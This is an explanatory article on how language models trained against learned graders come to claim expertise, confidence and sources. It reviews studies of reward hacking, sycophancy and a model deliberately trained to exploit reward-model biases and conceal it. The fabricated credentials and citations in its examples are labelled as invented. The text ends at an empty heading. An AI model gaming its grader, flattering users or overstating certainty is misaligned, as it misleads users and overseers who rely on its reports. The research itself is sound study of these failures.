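# How language models trained against learned graders come to claim expertise, confidence and sources

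## Learned graders and the ways a text can claim authority

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then on examples of good answers to instructions. Most then have the model's answers graded and train it to make the better-scoring answers more likely. An ordinary program can often grade arithmetic or computer code by comparing the result with a known answer or running tests. No such program exists for medical advice, essays or research reports, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second trained model as the grader.

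The model being trained, which writes the answers, is called the policy. A learned grader is any trained model whose score serves as the reward. Such a grader makes mistakes, and some of them may be biased in the same direction. If it gives slightly higher scores to answers that sound authoritative, the policy can get more reward by stating credentials, expressing certainty, naming sources or vouching for its own work, without being right more often. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without an improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

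### From answer to score to update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a round of training in three steps. First, the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, drawing each token at random according to probabilities that depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Next, the grader reads the prompt and answer and returns a score. Finally, an optimizer changes the policy's weights a little to make the tokens of a high-scoring answer more probable and those of a low-scoring answer less probable. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from examples to copy. A run repeats the cycle over thousands of batches or more, usually with a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of its starting point.

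"High-scoring" often means high compared with other answers to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy writes several answers and the training compares each score with the group's average. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), this comparison replaces the separate trained network that older methods used to estimate the expected score. If every answer in the group is wrong, but one contains a claim of authority that raises its score, that answer still scores above the average, and the update makes it more probable.

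A grader can also be useful without changing the model's weights. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Experimenters use this as a substitute for training that takes less compute, because they can raise n to select more strongly for high scores and see which features of the answers increase.

Learned graders come in two main forms. One is the reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. It learns from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person, or sometimes another model, chose. In the standard formula, the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and if A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores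 until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The data doesn't include the reasons for those choices. If people tended to pick the answer that sounded more confident, and that answer was often also the better one, the data may not show whether they picked it for its confidence or its quality.

A model judge is a language model that receives a question, one or two answers, and written instructions to score the answers or pick the better one. The instructions often include a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, Σ w_k s_k, where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight. In the version that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge outputs "True" or "False" for each criterion, and "True" adds that criterion's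 full weight to the reward.

The wording of the criteria then shapes what the policy learns, and many criteria concern how an answer is presented. Lambert reprints a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. It calls for exactly five artifacts, from different cultures, with a sense of intrigue. Only one item mentions accuracy, along with clarity and good organization. A sample rubric in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), for a question about companies, includes the criterion "Uses precise and professional language," which an answer full of invented facts could meet.

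Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but fairly unbiased, while preference data from models is clean but biased. Bias is the greater worry for authority claims because random errors tend to cancel over many answers, whereas a judge that gives the same undeserved credit every time supplies a steady signal that training picks up.

### Six kinds of authority claim

An authority claim is text that presents the speaker's identity or confidence, other people's agreement, or a source as the reason to believe something. For example, a policy that wrongly answers "yes" to the question "Is 1,001 a prime number?" could support its answer in six ways.

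| Kind of claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Own expertise | "I have taught number theory for twenty years, and 1,001 is prime." |
| Endorsement by others | "Two professional mathematicians reviewed this answer and agreed with it." |
| Stated confidence | "There is no doubt at all that 1,001 is prime." |
| Citation | "Halvorsen's *Tables of Primes*, page 41, lists 1,001 as prime." |
| Self-certification | "I have checked every possible divisor, and this answer is correct and complete." |
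| Appeal to a rule or policy | "By standard convention, a number with no factor from 2 to 6 counts as prime." |

The book, the convention and the reviewers are all fictitious. None of the six sentences includes the fact that settles the question, 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. An answer that gave this multiplication would need no authority, since any reader or grader could check it. Self-certification deserves particular attention because it takes the place of the work. The sentence describes a search for divisors that appears nowhere in the answer.

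This sorting overlaps with an earlier one in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025). Hwang, Lee and colleagues drew on Aristotle's account of rhetoric to define seven kinds of persuasive sentence, then added them to wrong solutions of mathematics problems before a model judge scored them. "Authority" sentences (an expert has validated this) and "majority" sentences (about 93% of people agree) are both endorsements by others. "Consistency" sentences tell the judge that it has approved such reasoning before, which comes close to an appeal to a rule. The other four kinds appeal to the judge's goodwill without claiming authority. They are flattery, pity, an appeal to repay the writer's effort, and a reminder that the judge is a model that values logic. Mathematics suits such a test well because the added sentences do not affect whether a solution is correct, so any rise in the score is an error by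 the judge.

### Claims in the text and labels on it

A grader can also receive information about an author from outside the answer, through an authorship label such as "written by a physician" or "written by model X". The policy writes every token of its answer, so training can directly reinforce a boast inside it. Whoever assembles the grader's input normally supplies the label, so changes in the policy's writing don't alter it. Labels can still distort scores, for example when a judge comparing answers from two named models gives one of the names extra credit.

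The well-known judge instructions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert quotes in full, present the answers as coming from "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" and tell the judge not to favor certain names. These measures address labels, but do nothing about a sentence inside answer A that reports the approval of two mathematicians. Some cases are borderline. If a policy ends its answer with "Reviewed by the Department of Mathematics", the line looks like a label, but it belongs with the claims in the text because the policy wrote it.

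### When the claim is good evidence

People often rely on authority, usually with good reason. A citation is good evidence when the source exists, is reliable and supports the sentence it's attached to. An endorsement counts if the reviewers are real and reviewed the work. A claim that all tests pass is informative when the test output is attached, and an appeal to a rule is fair if the rule exists and covers the case. First-person credentials are the weakest of these, since a language model has no medical licence and hasn't spent twenty years teaching.

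Stated confidence is good evidence if a writer is right more often when sounding sure than when sounding doubtful. For example, if 60 of 100 answers are right, and "I am certain" appears in 48 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, then an answer containing the phrase is right about 86% of the time (48 out of 56). Giving credit for the phrase therefore helps a grader pick out right answers. But if training on that grader teaches the policy to write "I am certain" every time, the phrase appears in all 100 answers while only 60 are still right. The grader's rule worked on the answers written before training, but the phrase no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

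Penalties slow this process down among people. Someone who falsely claims to have a medical licence can be taken to court, and an author who makes up references may lose their career. A model in training faces no penalty for such a claim unless the grader checks it.

A grader errs when it rewards a claim that nobody has checked against the facts. Marking down every firm statement or every reference would also be a mistake. "1,001 is not prime" needs no hedge, and a grader that penalized all confidence would push the policy toward vagueness.

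### Sycophancy, a close relative

The best-studied way for a model to win approval without being right is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It too has a harmless counterpart, which is appropriate agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as a fault only when the user's statement calls for correction or qualification. They treat flatly rejecting a valid claim as a separate fault.

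Changing the user's stated opinion distinguishes sycophancy from authority claims. A sycophantic answer changes with the opinion, but an authority claim requires no knowledge of the user. A model can make the same claim about twenty years of teaching to anyone, including a user whom it contradicts. "Good point, you're right" is sycophantic but claims no authority, while "As a cardiologist I must tell you that you are mistaken" claims authority without being sycophantic. Both can earn reward by raising an answer's score without changing its correctness.

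The classic evidence mixes two effects, agreement with the user and polished writing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The sycophantic answers were highly polished, because the experimenters drew 4,096 samples per misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. These answers outscored short corrections with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

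The 95% figure comes from comparing a persuasive essay with a bare correction, so some of the gap probably reflects detail and polish rather than agreement. The human half of the experiment also suggests this. Crowd-workers without internet access usually chose the truthful explanation over the sycophantic answer, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not voiced the mistaken belief themselves, so an answer that agreed with the user did not flatter them. Some who chose the sycophantic answer may have shared the misconception. The rest were persuaded by the text, which is also how a claim of authority has to work.

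More recent work shows that a learned grader can favor the truth on most prompts and still push a policy toward sycophancy on a large minority of them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

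The source of the tilt is less clear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human preference data and found only a weak preference for agreement. In a set from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer of a pair in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a newer set from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, though in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena it was also strong when users made invalid moral claims.

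They then tested model judges by having a language model write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. One rubric gave credit to answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 steps of GRPO, small policies trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for policies trained on rubrics with the opposite emphasis. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they looked likely to produce it. Another 20 values, picked at random, moved the rate in both directions. Still, the result shows how a well-meant criterion can train a policy to behave in ways nobody intended. A criterion such as "professional language" could similarly train a policy to sound authoritative.

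*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious objection to blaming the grader. It measures sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. After training on example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the paper's tests combines sycophancy with claims of authority, though a simulated user makes the claims, not the model. The user disputes a correct answer, at first plainly and then with appeals to credibility and with citations, and the test counts how often the model gives way.

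Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the objection. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the example answers, so a grader may still have had an indirect influence. The lesson still applies to authority claims. A policy that cites imaginary books after training against a grader may have cited them before, and only a comparison with the earlier checkpoint can show what the grader added.

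## How a small preference in the grader becomes a habit in the policy

In an idealized training run, how much a habit grows can be predicted from three numbers: how often the starting model makes the claim, how much the claim adds to the reward, and how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point.

### Where training settles

The usual objective is to maximize the average reward minus β × KL. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. For each answer the policy writes, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that does best on this objective:

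π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer. π_ref(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, and π*(y | x) is the probability after ideal training. r(x, y) is the grader's score, and exp(z) means e^z. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the policy move far from the starting model. Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

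The exponential comes from a balance between reward and penalty. At the optimum, r − β·ln(π*/π_ref) has the same value for every answer, because otherwise shifting probability from a lower-valued answer to a higher-valued one would still improve the objective. Solving for π* gives the formula. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts how control theorists used it before language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

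Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains an authority claim, which adds b to its score. Dividing the formula for that answer by the formula for the other cancels everything they share and leaves exp(b/β). If the claim adds b to the score wherever it appears, ideal training multiplies the odds of the claim by that factor.

Suppose the claim appears in 1% of the starting model's answers, so its odds are 1 to 99. With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is e^5, or about 148. The odds become 148 to 99, and the claim appears in about 60% of answers. With b = 0.2, the factor is e^2, or about 7.4, and the claim appears in about 7%. The table extends the example, and its second column uses the reward-model formula σ(r_A − r_B) to express each bonus as a preference between two otherwise identical answers.

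| Bonus for the claim | How often the answer with the claim wins a comparison | Factor on the odds (β = 0.1) | Share of answers with the claim after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 20 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 148 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 1,097 | 92% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A preference of 62 to 38 would look mild in an audit of the grader, yet it raises the share of answers that make the claim from 1% to 60%. Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters here because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant.

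Real answers with and without the claim also differ in other ways. While studying sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues proved that, in general, a habit grows exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average of exp(r/β) than the answers that don't. The change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the habit's starting share, so a habit that the starting model almost never or almost always shows changes little.

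Because the condition averages exponentials, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose answers without the claim all score 0, while 90% of those with it score −0.3 and the other 10% score +0.4. The claim lowers the score on average, and at β = 1 training makes it rarer. At β = 0.1 its odds rise more than fivefold, because training heavily favors the tenth of answers in which the claim raises the score. A claim's average effect on the score can therefore wrongly suggest that training will make the claim rarer.

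### When otherwise equal answers tie

Actual training takes many small steps. In GRPO, the comparison with the group yields a number called the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the step. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a tool in an open training library, gives the standard formula:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where r_i is the reward of answer i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

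Suppose the policy writes eight equally good answers, and one of them contains a claim that earns a bonus of b. That answer lies 7b/8 above the mean, and the other seven lie b/8 below it. The standard deviation is √7·b/8. Dividing by it gives the answer with the claim an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and each of the others −0.38. The b has cancelled, so a bonus of 0.01 has the same effect as a bonus of 0.5. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which makes the advantage 2.47. Most add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only for extremely small bonuses.)

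A lone correct answer gets the same advantage. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the standard deviation for a group of N answers in which k earn 1 and the rest earn 0. For one correct answer in eight, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the advantage is again √7. When all eight answers are wrong, training therefore pushes the policy toward the one that makes the claim as hard as it would have pushed toward the only correct answer.

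Without the claim, the policy would have learned nothing from the tied group, since every advantage would have been zero. In a group with real differences in quality, the bonus hardly matters. Suppose four answers are right and earn 1, four are wrong and earn 0, and one of the wrong ones gains 0.05 from a claim. Its advantage is −0.92, compared with about −1.02 for the other wrong answers, so training still makes it less likely.

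A small bias therefore gets its influence from ties. Ties can be common, as they are with rubric scores in some real training runs. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films and rewarded each title that a Reddit user had also suggested. In more than half of the comparisons among eight lists, all eight got the same score.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this for training without a penalty. When two outputs are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them strictly best, and the ideal policy then jumps to it instead of shifting gradually. Best-of-n selection shows the same effect without any training. If answers are otherwise equal but 1% of them make the claim, and the grader slightly prefers those, the best of 8 will make the claim 8% of the time and the best of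 64 will make it 47% of the time.

Normalization also weakens the KL penalty. When the answers in a group would otherwise get the same score, the division gives any bonus roughly the effect of a two-point bonus. At β = 0.1, an actual two-point bonus would put the claim in practically every answer.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation on agents that carry out tasks in a simulated household described in text. Agents earned 10 points for success and 0 for failure, plus a small bonus for getting better at predicting the next observation. The advantages were about equally large with bonus sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and every run collapsed, with agents completing at most 1% of their tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of runs without the bonus. Wang's groups pooled up to 200 steps, which allows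 much larger advantages than a group of eight, so a policy that learns authority claims would not necessarily collapse. The cancellation follows from the formula and applies to groups of either size.

Reward models rarely produce exact ties, but near-ties cause a similar problem because the division also magnifies noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this "illusory advantage" and identifies it as a cause of reward hacking in image generators, whose pictures often receive almost identical scores. For text, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division raised a trained model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 from 57% to 61%, as judged by GPT-4o, itself a learned grader. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

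The worst case doesn't always happen. When Li and colleagues rewarded each title by the share of users who suggested it, one vote out of 40 could count as much as all 40. One run with this reward drifted far from its starting model after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally after the researchers added a control on list length.

A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, the standard formula gives its largest advantages on prompts where nearly all the answers score alike. Without the division, a bonus of 0.05 on one answer in eight gives an advantage of 0.04 instead of 2.65. Training still favors the claim, but the habit grows slowly enough that a KL penalty or the end of the run can limit it.

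### How the claim stops being evidence

In the earlier example, "I am certain" lost its value as evidence once every answer contained it. The formula for ideal training shows how small a bonus is enough to cause this. Suppose that before training, a claim appears in 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so seeing it triples the odds that an answer is right. If half of all answers are right, then 75% of answers with the claim are right.

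Training on a fixed bonus for the claim makes it more common in both right and wrong answers. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 raises the shares to 92% and 65%, and the claim then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.4. A bonus of 0.5 raises them to 99.6% and 97.4%, and the multiplier falls to 1.02. Once the claim accompanies 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, readers can't use it to tell them apart, even if the policy has become more accurate.

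The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because sending one doesn't itself change either party's payoff. The sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the messages become more informative as the two parties' interests come closer together. If the sender wants the same decision whatever the truth is, the receiver learns nothing from the message. A policy is in that position if it earns the same bonus for "I am certain" whether its answer is right or wrong.

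Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows how a signal can stay informative. Employers can't observe ability directly, but getting a degree takes able workers less effort than it takes others. If the extra pay for a degree is enough to justify the effort for able workers but not for the rest, only the able ones get a degree. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the courses taught nothing useful. The signal works because it is harder to send when it is false. In the earlier example of whether 1,001 is prime, the multiplication 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 is this kind of signal, because no such working exists for a wrong answer. But a model can write "I have checked every possible divisor" just as easily whether its answer is right or wrong.

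The KL penalty discourages the claim slightly more in wrong answers than in right ones. The starting model made the claim less often in wrong answers, so adding it there moves the policy further from its starting point. A bonus several times larger than β far outweighs this difference.

The problem is also worse in training than in the economic models. A rational receiver would notice that everyone now sends the signal and stop giving it weight. A frozen reward model keeps adding the same bonus after the claim has stopped being informative, unless developers retrain it on the policy's new answers.

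### What has to hold for the habit to form

The optimizer can only reinforce text it has sampled, so the policy has to write the claim at least occasionally. *SAGE* (2026) makes the general point that this kind of training multiplies the starting probabilities, so answers the starting model rarely gives stay rare even when they earn reward. If a claim appears once in a million answers, a factor of 148 raises it to only about 1 in 6,700. A practical run might never sample the claim and so never reinforce it.

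Making the claim must also be easier than writing a better answer. A policy might solve a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, for one extra point, and make a claim worth half a point once in 100. Early in training, the pull toward a feature is roughly its frequency times its bonus, so the pull toward the claim is about five times as strong. The formula for the end point favors the correct solution because its bonus is larger. But a correct answer can also contain the claim and receive both bonuses, so learning to solve the problem does not remove the habit. A sentence about credentials also fits any question, whereas the policy has to learn to solve each kind of problem.

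Finally, the preference becomes a habit only if nothing else in the reward cancels the bonus. A rubric item that subtracts half a point for claiming unsupported credentials would offset a bonus of the same size, and a larger deduction would make such claims rarer than they were before training.

### How a policy first comes across the claim

The simplest way for these claims to appear in a model's output is by chance. The huge body of text it was trained on includes people stating credentials, citing books and vouching for their own accuracy, so random sampling will sometimes produce such sentences.

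Imitation supplies claims of expertise, confidence and sources more often, since the example answers may come from an older model that learned habits from its own grader, a gap that Yang and colleagues acknowledged. The starting share of a claim strongly affects its final share. With a bonus of 0.2 at β = 0.1, a claim that starts at 1% ends at 7%, while one that starts at 10% ends at 45%.

A policy can also learn what graders reward from documents about them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed this at Anthropic in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, by rebuilding a model that the company had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it did so. They trained the openly available Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. One supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores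 to recipes that include chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.

Next, the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt. For some, they told the model to maximize its reward-model score and had it plan how to exploit the biases. A classifier counted the biases each answer exploited, and that count served as the reward. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The data covered 46 of the biases and left out five others that the documents had described.

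After DPO, the model exploited both the trained biases and the five held-out ones more often. It had read about the held-out biases, but the researchers had tried to filter every example of them out of the DPO data. Training only on the high-scoring answers instead made the model exploit the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often, possibly because the filter had missed answers that passed up a chance to exploit the held-out biases.

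The experiment shows that a model can turn a description of a grader into behavior, and that rewarding some of the described habits can strengthen others. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers instructed the model to exploit the biases when they collected answers, and they counted exploits instead of using a real reward model. A weaker prompt had much less effect. When they showed the finished model a news article about a new reward-model preference, it followed that preference only slightly more often than preferences attributed to other sources, such as an academic reviewer, and the difference was within the margin of error. But published studies also describe graders that favor citations or confident wording, and later models may well be trained on those studies.

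### What can keep the habit from forming

A strong KL penalty is the most direct obstacle. With β = 1 instead of 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 raises the claim from 1% of answers to only 1.6%. But a strong penalty also limits the improvements developers want, and many runs have no penalty at all. Hugging Face's trainer sets β to 0 by default, and its documentation describes this as common practice. Under the formula, the claim can then reach 100% of answers, and the length of the run and the limits on how far each update can move the policy are what restrain it.

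Developers can also weaken a strong penalty without changing β. Some periodically replace the frozen reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty measures distance from a newer model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that in the ideal case k rounds of this are equivalent to dividing β by k. Ten rounds at β = 1 would bring the claim back to 60%. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β led to equivalent reward model scores, but the resets produced answers that were actually better.

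The grader may also score answers lower for making the claim, and the same mathematics then makes the claim rarer. A deduction of 0.5 at β = 0.1 would cut a habit from 50% of answers to 0.7%. Sycophancy fell in the same way on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested. More optimization is harmful only where the grader rewards the wrong behavior.

Deliberate penalties are less dependable under GRPO, because normalization limits their effect too. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers a stronger checker that examines a random sample of answers and imposes a very large penalty on any cheating it finds. If it catches one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage can't fall below about −2.5, however large the penalty. The other seven each get about +0.35, including any that cheated without being caught. In one of the paper's examples, with four cheating answers and four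 honest failures, training pushed strongly against cheating when every answer was checked, but the net effect was close to zero when checks were sparse. Even a penalty that works can cause a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues found that penalizing length made a policy overconfident.

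## How graders respond to stated confidence

A policy can state its confidence as a number ("Confidence: 9 out of 10"), with what linguists call a strengthener ("I'm certain it's Canberra"), or with a weakener, commonly called a hedge ("I'm not sure, but it may be Canberra"). A plain answer, such as "It's Canberra", contains neither a strengthener nor a weakener.

A grader that prefers "I'm certain it's Canberra" to "it may be Canberra" could be rewarding certainty or punishing doubt. The only way to tell is to compare how it scores each answer with how it scores "It's Canberra." A policy would learn to overstate its certainty if the grader rewards certainty, and to stop admitting that it might be wrong if the grader punishes doubt.

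### Numerical scores

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports an early test of how graders respond to numerical confidence scores. Leng, Huang and colleagues used RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They put an instruction before each prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then added a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. They mainly tested ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model that can also be used as a reward model because of its DPO training.

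When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, the models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the better or worse one for its prompt. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer the high one, the models preferred the worse answer much more often than they had without scores. The other reward models in the study all had the same bias, to varying degrees. The bias was weaker but still present without the instruction asking for a confidence score.

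Every comparison was between a high confidence score and a low one, with no option that omitted the score, so the design can't show whether graders reward certainty, penalize doubt, or do both.

Leng and colleagues also trained policies against an ordinary reward model. One run used normal prompts, and in another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. To test whether the scores still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, they used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do this no better than chance.

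When a policy based on Llama 3 8B answered science exam questions directly, the AUC for how well its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones was 0.61 before this training, 0.65 after the normal run and 0.50, which is chance, after the run that asked for scores. On common-sense questions the figures were 0.59, 0.58 and 0.51. After the run that asked for scores, the policy's stated confidence was almost useless as evidence that an answer was right. The formula for ideal training predicts this result when a claim earns the same bonus in right and wrong answers. A second policy, based on Mistral 7B, did not show this drop, so the outcome also depends on the starting model or its reward model.

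Newer reward models reward stated confidence somewhat more when the answer is right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label each of five reward models scored highest. An ideal grader would score "high" highest on right answers and "low" highest on wrong ones. The correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.35 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. It was 0.27, 0.18 and 0.07 for three other recent models, and practically zero for an older model from the OpenAssistant project.

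### Rewarding certainty or punishing doubt

The clearest evidence on the effect of wording comes from an earlier test of the same OpenAssistant model. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used it to score replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" The replies consisted only of opening words such as "I think it's", with no capital named, so correctness could not affect the score. Across 183 question-and-reply pairs, plain openings averaged 4.03, those expressing certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86.

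This model scored strengthened openings 3.21 points lower than plain ones, and hedged openings lower still. Under the usual reward-model formula, gaps of this size mean that a plain opening would beat a strengthened one 96% of the time, and a strengthened one would beat a hedged one 94% of the time. The model therefore rewarded openings for not hedging, but not for boasting. Reward models are seldom given such unfinished replies, though, so the gaps might be smaller for complete answers.

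Human annotators preferred the same order, but much less strongly. Zhou and colleagues examined four preference datasets used to train the reward model. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of the preferred texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, while hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose plain text 9% more often than strengthened text. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text.

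Even so, when a prompt asked how sure they were, the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models trained on human feedback used more strengtheners than hedges, while the base models did the reverse. A likely explanation is that a request to state a level of certainty rules out a plain answer, so the model has to choose between a strengthener and a hedge, and the strengthener scores higher.

A model that stops hedging takes useful information away from its readers, even if it doesn't boast. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models that the public was using in 2023 and found that answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, while answers with hedges were right only 32% of the time. The strengtheners were badly overconfident, but hedges still marked answers that were more likely to be wrong.

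Suppose 30% of a policy's answers contain a hedge and the grader deducts 0.5 for it. At β = 0.1, ideal training cuts that share to about 0.3%. Readers then treat the plain, unhedged answers as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard questions about capitals. The participants chose to rely on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

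A grader can reasonably prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct answer, since the doubt was unnecessary. According to Fein and colleagues, a capable grader should rank plain correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, then hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers last. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

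All five reward models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged one. Hedging only the right answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average. Four of the five were recent models, and three of those came from a series whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. These recent models therefore still penalize expressions of doubt, as did the older model that Zhou and colleagues studied.

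### Model judges and hedged answers

Model judges treated hedges less uniformly. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five judges questions, each with a reference answer and an answer to accept or reject. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's right and wrong answers, as marked by people, that each judge accepted. The percentage for wrong answers is the judge's false-positive rate.

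| Judge | Right, plain | Right, strengthened | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, strengthened | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

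If acceptance by Llama 3 8B were the reward, hedging would lower a policy's acceptance rate by 47 percentage points on right answers and 40 on wrong ones. The policy would do best never to hedge, even when it was likely to be wrong. Strengtheners also lowered acceptance in most cases, which again suggests that these graders did not favor boastful answers.

GPT-4 Turbo is the exception, accepting hedged answers slightly more often than plain ones here. But it was also more lenient toward hedged answers that were wrong, and this leniency disappeared when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. It picked the right one 92.9% of the time when both were plain and 86.3% of the time when only the right one was hedged. In the same test, GPT-4o fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama 3 8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is below chance.

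Rejecting some of the hedged answers may be reasonable. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge could treat as declining to answer. This justification is weaker when the alternative is an unhedged answer that is wrong.

The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a ranking of models. With Llama 3 70B as judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers without changing their content, they won only 22.8% of the time. Developers have since replaced all five judges with stronger models. The larger judges in the study generally changed their verdicts less, though GPT-4o rejected many more of the hedged right answers in the table than Llama 3 70B did.

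### Assertive answers and human raters

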